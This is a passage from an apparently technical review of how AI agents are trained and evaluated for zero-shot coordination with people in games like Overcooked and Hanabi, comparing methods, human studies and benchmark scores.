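Sarkar and colleagues tested β in a small game called Balance Beam. Two players on a line of five spaces must both move at every step, and they score by landing on the same space. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. With β at 0, the second partner stepped off in 16 per cent of its games with the first and scored only 1.62 out of 2 in self-play. At 0.5, it never stepped off, and its self-play score was a perfect 2. At 1, it made the same moves as the first partner in 24 per cent of their games, so too much weight on good faith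 began to make the conventions alike.

For *Overcooked*, the researchers generated eight conventions. They then trained one agent to play well with itself while imitating whichever convention fitted the current situation, instead of training a best response to all eight. They tested the agent with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen.

| Partner | Average score |
|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 3.68 |
| CoMeDi without mixed-play | 2.48 |
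| Agent trained on partners that act differently | 2.24 |
| Self-play agent | 2.08 |
| Expert human | 3.25 |

Twenty of the 25 people followed the first of CoMeDi's eight conventions, which came from ordinary self-play, more often than any other. Three mostly followed the eighth and two the third, and nobody kept to one convention throughout. Three of the eight conventions hardly ever appeared, but the agent had to learn them too.

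Developers can also vary partners by changing their rewards. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), partners receive extra rewards or penalties for particular events. Picking up an onion, for instance, might be worth 5, 0 or −5 points. This produces partners with strong preferences for certain jobs, but the developer has to decide which events might matter to people.

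### Learning from records of human play

Records of human games show which conventions people use, but clones trained on those records tend to miss some of the variety. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* compares people and clones by the share of soups each player delivers and the share of onions each puts in the pot. In three kitchens, the clones did not cover the full range of human play.

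A clone can also blend conventions. Suppose half of the people in the records always circle clockwise and the other half anticlockwise. A clone with no memory may learn to pick a direction at random each time, which none of those people did.

*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) introduces GAMMA, a generative partner model designed to keep such styles separate. Like TALENTS, it summarises each player's behaviour as a short list of numbers. The developer can choose new numbers to generate practice partners who may not match anyone in the records. The records can come from people, simulated agents or both. When human records are scarce, the developer can learn the general range of behaviour from simulated games and then generate mostly partners whose numbers are close to those of real people.

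Developers can also use human records to restrict the agent itself. In human-regularised reinforcement learning, they first train a clone, π_BC, then train the agent, π, to maximise

*J*(π) − λ E[D_KL(π_BC(·|τ) ‖ π(·|τ))].

Here *J* is the average score, τ is what the player has seen so far, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The term D_KL, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's choices are from the clone's:

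D_KL = Σ_a π_BC(*a*|τ) log[π_BC(*a*|τ)/π(*a*|τ)].

It is zero if the agent chooses each action as often as the clone does, and infinite if the agent never takes an action that the clone sometimes takes.

Suppose that people play a card 80 per cent of the time in a certain position and discard it otherwise, but discarding is worth 1 point more with the agent's practice partner. The table shows how often the agent would learn to play the card.

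| Penalty weight λ | Agent plays the card |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 8% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 10 | 78% |

A low weight lets the agent develop a private convention with its practice partner, while a high weight makes it keep people's conventions but also copy their mistakes. The penalty doesn't separate conventions from mistakes because it depends only on how often people take each action. The developer has to find a weight that lets the agent correct obvious mistakes without changing what its signals mean.

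*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) uses this penalty to train Hanabi agents and reports that they keep human conventions while handling unfamiliar positions better than plain clones do. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applies a similar restriction to planning, imitation and reinforcement learning. In two large experiments with human Hanabi players, the resulting agent did better than an ordinary best response to a clone. But the method's first step requires a large amount of human data, which isn't available for many tasks.

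When there are no records, a person might be able to describe the convention. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023) uses a penalty to keep the agent close to the actions that a language model rates as consistent with a written instruction. Its Hanabi agents start from a level-1 off-belief policy, which has no conventions to unlearn. Starting from this policy also helps separate training runs reach the same final policy.

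### One partner, many kitchens

Varying the task during training can discourage an agent from adopting arbitrary conventions, even if it plays only with itself. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) call this method cross-environment cooperation (CEC) in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*.

The researchers first tested CEC in a small grid where two agents earn points by standing on different green squares. If the squares never move, self-play agents can learn that the red agent goes up and the blue agent goes down, and then fail with a partner that learned the reverse. FCP agents do better with new partners but fail if the squares move. The CEC agents trained with the squares and starting positions placed at random, so a rule such as "red goes up" was of little use. In the original grid, which the researchers had kept out of their training, the CEC agents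 scored 0.931 with new partners, compared with 0.955 for an agent that always responded perfectly.

For *Overcooked*, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ kitchens. They trained CEC, FCP and the other agents for 3 billion steps each, and again kept the five standard kitchens out of CEC's training. On 100 new kitchens, FCP scored zero, as did E3T, a self-play method in which the partner sometimes acts at random and the agent learns to predict its moves. Both had learned sequences of movements for one kitchen rather than a general way to make soup with a partner.

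Eighty people then each played in one of two standard kitchens. CEC scored higher with them than FCP did, even though FCP had trained in those kitchens and CEC had not. CEC scored lower than E3T, but people rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating, and it collided with them less often than any other agent did. Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC learned to keep out of people's way, which is useful in almost any kitchen. Doing so may also have lowered its score, because an agent that gives way to someone with a poor plan ends up helping to carry it out.

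CEC agents still form conventions. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested them in a game where two agents must meet at one of two goals. The agents did well when the goals moved, but scored lower when paired with a new partner. In *Overcooked*, some CEC agents preferred to set off clockwise from a certain position, and others anticlockwise.

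### Varying partners and kitchens together

Zhang and colleagues' own method, cross-environment co-play (CECP), uses these differences to train an agent. They first trained eight self-play agents on randomly generated kitchens and set two aside for testing. Early, middle and late versions of the other six became 18 frozen partners. The final agent then trained with those partners, also in randomly generated kitchens.

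Jha and colleagues had already tried combining varied partners with varied kitchens, but standard networks did not perform well. CECP adds a second task, predicting what the kitchen will look like one step later. To do this well, the agent must anticipate both its partner's move and how the kitchen ordinarily works. Training maximises the average score minus a multiple of the prediction error. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered cross-play scores.

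In the meeting game, CECP scored about twice as much as CEC when both the goals and the partner were new. The researchers then tested six methods with 73 people, using the ring-shaped kitchen and Counter Circuit, where cooks can pass onions over a central counter. Each person played in one kitchen, spending 200 time steps with an agent from each method. CECP scored significantly higher on average than the other five methods, which included FCP, CoMeDi and CEC. People also rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. Neither CECP nor CEC had trained in either kitchen, but the other four methods had.

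Zhang and colleagues measured how much each method's practice partners differed in their choices in the same situations. The average was 0.30 for CECP, 0.31 for FCP and 0.43 for CoMeDi. More varied partners are therefore not enough to produce a better agent, and CECP's advantage probably comes more from its varied kitchens and prediction task.

The researchers also found that a simple classifier could tell from the agent's internal activity whether a partner came from early, middle or late in training. The classifier became more accurate as the game went on. The agent acted on this information. With a skilled partner, it put its onion in the nearest pot and relied on the partner to add the last one. With a less skilled partner, it walked to a pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would start cooking. With people, the classifier's estimates loosely matched their self-reported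 *Overcooked* experience. Zhang and colleagues found better evidence that the agent recognises general skill than a particular partner's intentions. CECP may therefore work well with people without identifying their conventions.

### Blocking parts of the kitchen

Generating new kitchens requires control over the game's design. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, instead make partners treat parts of an existing game as off limits. In each round of training, the program picks one or more situations, such as a cook standing on a certain square, and penalises the partners for getting into them:

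new reward = ordinary reward − α × (1 if the situation is blocked, 0 otherwise).

If the blocked square is at the top of the ring, the partners may learn to carry onions around the bottom. In practice, the penalty also applies to situations similar to the blocked one, and it grows with the similarity.

Blocking the only supply of plates would make the partners useless. The program therefore estimates how much each block would lower the partners' score, Δ*V*, and chooses blocks with probability proportional to exp(−βΔ*V*). The value of β rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the program chooses at random at first and increasingly avoids harmful blocks. By the end, a block that lowers the score by 1 point is about 55 times as likely as one that lowers it by 5.

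The main agent spends about half of its practice with copies of itself and half with these blocked partners, without knowing which situations the partners are avoiding. In Counter Circuit, the average cross-play score fell from 168 to 69 without the copies and to 38 without the blocked partners.

Kang and colleagues first tested four agents that had to reach four different goals, which can be assigned in 24 ways. Self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves but only 77 in cross-play. FCP raised the cross-play score to 236, and state blocking raised it to 957. The next table gives cross-play scores for four *Overcooked* kitchens.

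| Kitchen | Self-play | FCP | GAMMA | E3T | CEC | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 74 | 38 | 52 | 168 |
| Ring | 41 | 166 | 142 | 98 | 175 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 182 | 165 | 219 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 129 | 105 | 81 | 160 |

The researchers tuned their method separately for each task, which may have widened its lead. Rankings of the older methods also vary between studies. GAMMA scored below FCP in all four of these kitchens, but when Li and colleagues tested TALENTS, GAMMA beat a best response to a whole population in three of four kitchens. Cross-play pairs each method with its own separately trained agents, so the methods in this table also faced different partners.

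The results with people are more directly comparable. Forty people played one-minute games without knowing which method had produced their partner. State blocking had the highest average score in all five standard kitchens, the fewest collisions per delivery and the best ratings for smooth teamwork. The study did not include CECP, and Zhang and colleagues did not test state blocking, so it is unclear which method works better with people.

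### What the agent learns from its partners

These methods prepare agents for different things, even when their scores are similar.

| Method | Practice partners | What the agent mainly learns |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Copies of itself | To expect its own convention |
| Best response to a clone | One imitation of people | To fit in with typical human play |
| FCP | Frozen agents of varied skill | To follow, and to make up for a weak partner |
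| CoMeDi | Agents with clashing conventions | To recognise which convention fits the situation |
| GAMMA | Generated partners | To follow a wide range of styles |
| Human-regularised training | Usually copies of itself | To use people's own conventions |
| CEC | Copies of itself in many kitchens | To rely on habits that work almost anywhere |
| CECP | Frozen agents in many kitchens | To judge a partner's skill and adjust |
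| State blocking | Copies, and partners that avoid certain situations | To follow partners who take unusual routes |

CEC comes closest to avoiding arbitrary conventions, the explicit aim of Other-Play and off-belief learning. None of the methods in the table trains an agent to persuade its partner to adopt a better convention.

The agent learns to give way immediately, mainly because its training partners are frozen. They never switch conventions, so the agent gains nothing by trying for a better one. Strouse and colleagues consider this tendency to give way an advantage because it prepares the agent to follow a person's lead. It becomes a weakness when the person is also waiting to follow, or would gladly switch to a better convention.

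A frozen partner may step aside when the agent blocks its path, but it will never change its convention in response to the agent keeping to a different one for several rounds. To learn when keeping to a convention will lead a partner to adopt it, an agent needs partners who can switch, like those in ConventionPlay, or an explicit reward for influencing its team, as in Influence-Based Team Steering.

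People do adapt in this way. In Carroll and colleagues' study, self-play agents in the cramped kitchen always delivered soup by the same route, even if someone was in the way, and people could learn to keep clear. The researchers think this is one reason self-play agents did less badly with people than with the human proxy. The clone-trained agent could not learn to use this ability because the clone it practised with never adapted.

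## Testing coordination with people and simulated people

Test partners can mislead researchers the same way practice partners can mislead agents. If no test partner ever changes convention, an agent that could lead people to a better convention will look no better than an agent that only follows.

### What to vary and what to hold constant

A useful test pairs the agent with partners it did not train with. These partners should follow several conventions, in proportions the researchers know. Suppose nine partners in ten circle the kitchen clockwise. An agent that always goes clockwise will do well in 90% of its games without recognising which convention its partner follows. With an even split, it will do well in only half of them.

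Tests should include some partners who are willing to switch conventions and some who are not. Sriraman and colleagues compared ConventionPlay with other methods using fixed partners, trained adaptive partners and hand-coded adaptive partners, and the ranking of the methods depended on the type of partner.

The number of rounds can also change which strategy does better. In Cat and Dog, removing the wall does better over one round, but signalling first does better over three.

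To learn which of these factors matters, researchers have to change one at a time and keep the task, the payoffs and the partners' skill the same. If the clockwise partners are also faster cooks, an agent may score better with them only because they are fast. Such differences are harder to control with people, who arrive with their own habits. Researchers could teach each half of the participants a different convention, then check that they follow it before the agent joins.

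### Why a high self-play score says little

The best Hanabi agents score almost perfectly when they play with copies of themselves. *Ataraxos*, the agent in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), averages 24.65 points out of 25 in two-player games and gets a perfect score in 78 per cent of them. But these scores do not show how well it would play with a stranger. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which established the game as a test for AI, teams of separately trained agents scored only slightly above zero.

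An agent with a poor self-play score can do better with people than one with an excellent score. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) collects published results for two-player games.

| Agent | Score with a copy | Score with people |
|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 15.8 |
| Self-play agent (SAD with card prediction) | 24.0 | 9.2 |
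| Intentional, a rule-based program | 12.6 | 15.0 |

Siu and colleagues warn that the conditions differed between studies. For example, both scores for the learned agents come from Hu and colleagues' test with members of a board-game club, which used only two shuffles of the deck. The difference of less than a point between Other-Play and Intentional therefore means little, but the self-play agent's drop of almost 15 points is too large to dismiss.

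### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

Tests with people are slow and hard to repeat. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, by Tin Dizdarević, Ravi Hammond and colleagues, replaces them with human proxies, simulated Hanabi players that every research team can use under the same conditions. The organisers keep the proxies on their own server. A team registers its experiment in advance and gets a single run of 1,000 games, so it cannot keep adjusting its agent to suit the proxies. Teams may train on 3,079 recorded human games, a small fraction of the data used to build the proxies.

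The organisers built the proxies from 147,621 games on hanab.live, a website for Hanabi players, of which 101,096 had two players and 46,525 had three. They first trained behavioural clones on these games, but the clones often failed when a game reached an unfamiliar situation. When playing with copies of themselves, the clones lost all their lives in 11 to 18 per cent of two-player games and 66 to 76 per cent of three-player games.

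The organisers therefore trained the clones further with human-regularised reinforcement learning, which penalises moving away from human play, with the penalty weighted between 0.1 and 0.3. This produced two proxies for two-player games and two for three-player games. They lost all their lives in fewer than 1 game in 250. The two-player proxies averaged 22.6 and 23.0 points, close to the 23.1 in the human games.

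Dizdarević and colleagues checked in several ways that the proxies still played like people:

- They paired the proxies with the original clones. One three-player clone averaged 7.2 points with two copies of itself but 18.9 with two proxies, so the proxies had evidently kept conventions that the clone understood. An agent trained without the penalty averaged only 6.9 with the same two proxies.
- They had the proxies predict people's actions in games that the organisers had kept out of training. The two-player proxies' first choice matched the person's 63 per cent of the time, which was 3 and 8 percentage points less often than the clones'. The three-player proxies managed 43 and 44 per cent.
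- They compared general habits. Two-player proxies gave a hint on 45 and 48 per cent of the turns when they could, compared with 47 per cent for people. They also knew about as much as people did about the cards they played.

Comparing habits is the weakest check, because two players could give the same number of hints while using opposite codes for them. The results with the clones are better evidence about conventions. But the clones are also programs, and the organisers had not yet tested the proxies with people, which they call the ultimate validation.

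The table gives the scores the organisers published with the challenge. The last two rows are reference scores from agents that had access to the full set of human games.

| Agent | Two players: average | Two players: median | Three players: average | Three players: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 | – | – |
| Best response to imitated humans | 19.41 | 20 | 11.89 | 12 |
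| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 | 11.55 | 6 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 | 12.87 | 18 |
| Human-regularised training | 12.76 | 15 | 14.03 | 16 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 6.34 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the human conventions | 9.91 | 0 | 14.62 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 | 14.38 | 18 |
| Clone trained on the public games | 2.12 | 0 | 3.31 | 0 |
| *Proxies with each other* | 22.76 | 23 | 20.86 | 21 |
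| *Best response to a clone trained on all the games* | 22.59 | 23 | 18.80 | 19 |

Off-belief learning came within 2 points of the proxies' own score without using any human games. Having only the public games to learn from lowered the score of the best response to imitated humans by about 3 points. With three players, every method scored at least 6 points below the proxies, but the organisers had no trained off-belief agent to test.

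The medians show that some agents usually did well but sometimes failed completely. Other-Play's two-player median was 19, but games in which the pair lost all their lives and scored zero pulled its average down to 13.91. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, scored zero in more than half of its two-player games, even when given a description of the conventions. For its average to reach 9.91, its other games must have averaged at least 20. The organisers ran only 100 games with each version of DeepSeek-R1, so its scores are less certain than the rest. It is also an old model. The best newer models in Ramesh and colleagues' tests reached the lower quartile of 80,699 human results, though they played with copies of themselves rather than with these proxies.

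In an optional second part of the challenge, agents predict people's moves in games the agents have not seen. The clone trained on the public games was the best of all entrants at prediction but had the lowest score as a partner. The agent built as a best response to imitated humans ranked second as a partner in two-player games but was among the worst at prediction. A clone can get most moves right and still lose the game through a few bad ones. An agent can also be a good partner without playing as a person would.

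### One community's conventions

All the proxies learned from players who follow the H-Group conventions, which the hanab.live community publishes and teaches. Dizdarević and colleagues point out that the conventions are a collection of techniques that players mix in different ways, so the proxies' play is not uniform. Still, the test does not require an agent to find out which of several rival systems its partner uses. An agent that had memorised the H-Group system could do very well on the test but fail with a family who had made up their own conventions.

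The players in the public games also score unusually well. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) reports an average score of 23.45 in the two-player public games, compared with 18.52 in a broader set from the same website.

Their results suggest that off-belief learning may succeed because its agents arrive at something close to the community's most common conventions. The convention gap measures how much less often plays fail than a literal reading of the hints would predict. When players in the challenge's public games played a card straight after a colour hint that pointed to it, the gap was 42.7 percentage points, compared with 40.3 for level-5 off-belief agents. People and agents differed most on plays that followed a hint about another card, as happens in a finesse. After colour hints of this kind, the gap was 48.9 points for people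 and 13.7 for the agents, but such indirect hints preceded only about 2 per cent of people's plays. However, two groups can have equal gaps without using the same conventions.

The challenge also does not measure how well an agent leads or repairs a misunderstanding. A proxy uses the current game's history, and Dizdarević and colleagues expect it to detect when a partner uses a different convention. But it learned from people who shared a system, and none of the checks tested how it responds to a partner who does not share that system. Its memory also covers only one game, so an agent cannot build up a convention with it over several games, as two people would.

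### From simulated partners to people

Researchers often rank training methods by their scores with simulated partners and assume the ranking would hold with people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) points out that few studies test this assumption directly, and describes a plan to do so with 100 people. Each person will play alone first, so the researchers can separate the agent's contribution from the person's own skill.

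The state-blocking study by Kang and colleagues is one of the few to test the same methods with copies of the agent, separately trained agents, a human proxy and people. It also counts collisions per delivery, which measures clashes over routes more directly than the score does.

The choice of people can matter as much as the choice of agent. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, the agents generally did better with less experienced Hanabi players, while experts did best with other experts. This is only a trend, because the researchers had few games at each skill level, but it is plausible, since experts have more conventions for an agent to get wrong. The researchers gave all players random usernames and made the agents pause for longer over difficult decisions, so that people could not easily tell which partners were programs.

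If a study tests only one trained copy of each agent, that copy's conventions may happen to suit people. Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by drawing each participant's partner at random from eight training runs of the same method. Network delays can also distort results, because a person may mistake a slow connection for hesitation. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) describes free software that runs experiments in the participant's browser and compensates for lag between players.

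### When people prefer a partner that scores no better

Siu and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 29 people played three games of Hanabi with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules. Other-Play had the best published record with unfamiliar partners, while SmartBot had not been designed for them. The researchers varied the order and did not tell people which agent they were playing with.

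Scores with SmartBot and Other-Play did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better, felt that it understood them better, and thought it was the better player. Mental effort was the only rating that didn't clearly favor either agent. Much of the difference came from experienced players, who rated Other-Play far lower than novices did. Both groups rated SmartBot about the same.

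Even people who did much better with Other-Play could dislike it. One person scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, but still expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Others complained that Other-Play ignored their hints. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which they cannot do when their partner's moves make no sense to them.

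The experiment shows that a test that records only the score can miss a strong and consistent preference. It compared only one agent of each kind, so it does not show that people prefer rule-based partners in general, and it was too small to establish that the two agents were equally good. In a later experiment with 241 people, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) found that the final score predicted people's preferences less well than other measures of how an agent played.

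### Measuring how cooperative a partner seems

Studies of human-AI teams often write their own questionnaires, which makes their results hard to compare. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) presents two standard questionnaires, tested with 409 people in three studies. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 statements about the partner, for example that it "made clear what it wanted to achieve". Others concern whether the partner was predictable and responded to guidance. The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements about the sense of being a team, the person's own contribution and the partner's. People rate each statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree).

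In the first study, 94 students played two games of Hanabi with each of three partners and then rated them for cooperativity.

| Partner | Average rating out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Another person | 4.1 |
| Piers, a rule-based agent | 3.7 |
| Rainbow, a learned agent | 2.4 |

Rainbow had learned the game by playing with Piers and had adapted to only one partner's habits, so its low rating is unsurprising. The difference in ratings between Piers and the human partner was small but significant. It may partly reflect players' attitudes toward AI, because after the games but before the ratings, the researchers revealed whether each partner was a person or a program.

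In the other two studies, 182 people checked facts with four versions of a chatbot, and 133 drivers of electric cars rated their route planner. The cooperativity scale gave consistent results in all three settings. The teaming scale was less reliable in one respect, because Hanabi players' answers to the three statements about their own contribution were not very consistent with one another.

Neither scale can identify a clash of conventions. Ratings of cooperativity and competence were closely correlated, at 0.74 on average. Someone whose partner misreads a hint may conclude that the partner is bad at the game. Researchers would have to compare ratings of equally skilled partners whose conventions match or clash with the rater's to find out how much of a low rating comes from the clash.

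### Can an agent learn a partner from earlier games?

A language model can pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without further training. In-context reinforcement learning applies the same idea to agents, which receive a record of their recent actions and rewards and should do better as the record grows. The method has worked for agents acting alone. It also seems well suited to learning a partner's convention, since the record contains evidence of how the partner behaves.

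In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in a harder version of *Overcooked*. Each cook sees only a small area, the recipe changes after every correct delivery, and wrong deliveries lose points. Partners keep the same policy throughout, so any improvement must come from the agent.

The practice data for each kitchen came from learning agents paired with 80 teammates, which the researchers trained with four methods, including Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi. The test teammates came from four families of hand-written programs. The least capable needed a lot of help to make a dish, the next kept to its own part of the kitchen, the third worked through fixed steps, and the most capable looked for the most useful job. One track of the test used these new teammates in familiar kitchens, and the other in new kitchens.

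Two of the agents learned by imitating records. Algorithm Distillation learned from the histories of agents improving with practice, and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer learned to predict the best action from a sample of experience. A third, AMAGO-Offline, learned from the same data but was trained to maximize reward directly. The table shows average scores per game.

| Agent | New teammates, familiar kitchens | New teammates, new kitchens |
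|---|---|---|
| Algorithm Distillation | 8.1 | 2.6 |
| Decision-Pretrained Transformer | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| AMAGO-Offline | 8.3 | 3.4 |
| Random actions | 7.4 | 8.0 |

The trained agents hardly beat random actions in familiar kitchens and did worse in new ones. Jing and colleagues also compared the agents' average scores in the first 20 and last 20 of 100 games with the same teammate, and found almost no gain. Larger networks, a different kind of memory and direct information about the teammate's actions did not solve the problem. Lengthening the record from 250 time steps (two and a half games) to 10,000 did not solve it either, though this helped a little in some kitchens.

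These results are strong evidence that the methods do not transfer easily from solo tasks to teamwork. They are weaker evidence about conventions, because the test teammates differed mainly in how much they could do alone. In four of the six familiar kitchens, both imitating agents scored zero with the two least capable families and exactly 40 with the most capable one. An agent acting at random scored almost the same, so the teammate determined the result. The main comparison is with random play rather than with a best response to each teammate, so it is unclear how many points an agent could have gained by adapting.

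### Measures that bear on the choice of response

An average score cannot show whether an agent was right to probe, play safe or commit. Suppose Alice plays ten rounds of Cat and Dog with each of many Bobs, three-quarters of whom share her code. Each Bob keeps the same code in every round. If Alice knew a Bob's code from the start, she would earn 100 points with him.

| Alice's approach | Average total | Average loss against an informed Alice | Total with the worst Bob | Rounds until they agree on a code |
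|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always removes the wall | 50 | 50 | 50 | Never |
| Signals first, then uses Bob's code | 95 | 5 | 80 | 1 or 2 |
| Always uses her own code | 50 | 50 | −100 | 1 or never |

Alice's average total is the same whether she removes the wall or commits, but removing the wall is safe with every Bob, while committing is disastrous with a quarter of them. Her total with the worst Bob shows this difference. Her regret is how much less she gets than an Alice who knows Bob's convention, averaged over all the Bobs.

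Tests can also measure how many points the agent loses while it probes. If Alice's first signal fails, she earns 15 fewer points in that round than if she had removed the wall. She recovers those points over the next three rounds, so a test that stopped after two would make her probe look like a mistake.

The next table shows which of these measures several tests report in their main results.

| Test | Loss against an informed agent | Rounds until agreement | Losses while probing | Worst partner | Person's effort or trust |
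|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| ConventionPlay | In the matrix game | In the matrix game | Only as part of the total | No | No |
| Villin and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Jing and colleagues | No | Only scores over time | No | By type of teammate | No |
| Siu and colleagues (2021) | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Li and colleagues (TALENTS) | No | No | No | No | Yes |

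None of these tests reports all five. The two tests with people leave out how long a pair took to agree on a convention and how many points they lost in the meantime. A developer would need both figures to decide how long an agent should probe before giving up.

To report how long pairs take to agree, researchers need a rule for when a pair has agreed. They might require five matches in a row, which two players choosing at random between two options would achieve in any given five rounds only about 3 per cent of the time. They also have to count the pairs who never agree. Suppose that in a 20-round test, one agent agrees with half of its partners after 2 rounds and never agrees with the rest, while another agrees with everyone after 4. The first agent looks twice as fast if the researchers leave out the failures, but it averages 11 rounds to the second agent's 4 if they count each failure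 as 20 rounds.

The effort people report is hard to interpret without the score. Siu and colleagues found that some people reported little mental effort with Other-Play because they had become frustrated and stopped trying to work with it. Li and colleagues asked about workload, trust and how smoothly the team worked, which makes it easier to tell whether people found the partnership easy or gave up on it.

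A good score and a low workload do not show which partner adapted. When people gave way to self-play agents in the ring-shaped kitchen, the pair's score reflected coordination that the person had provided. Researchers could identify who adapted by using the recordings they already keep to count how often each partner changed direction after a collision.
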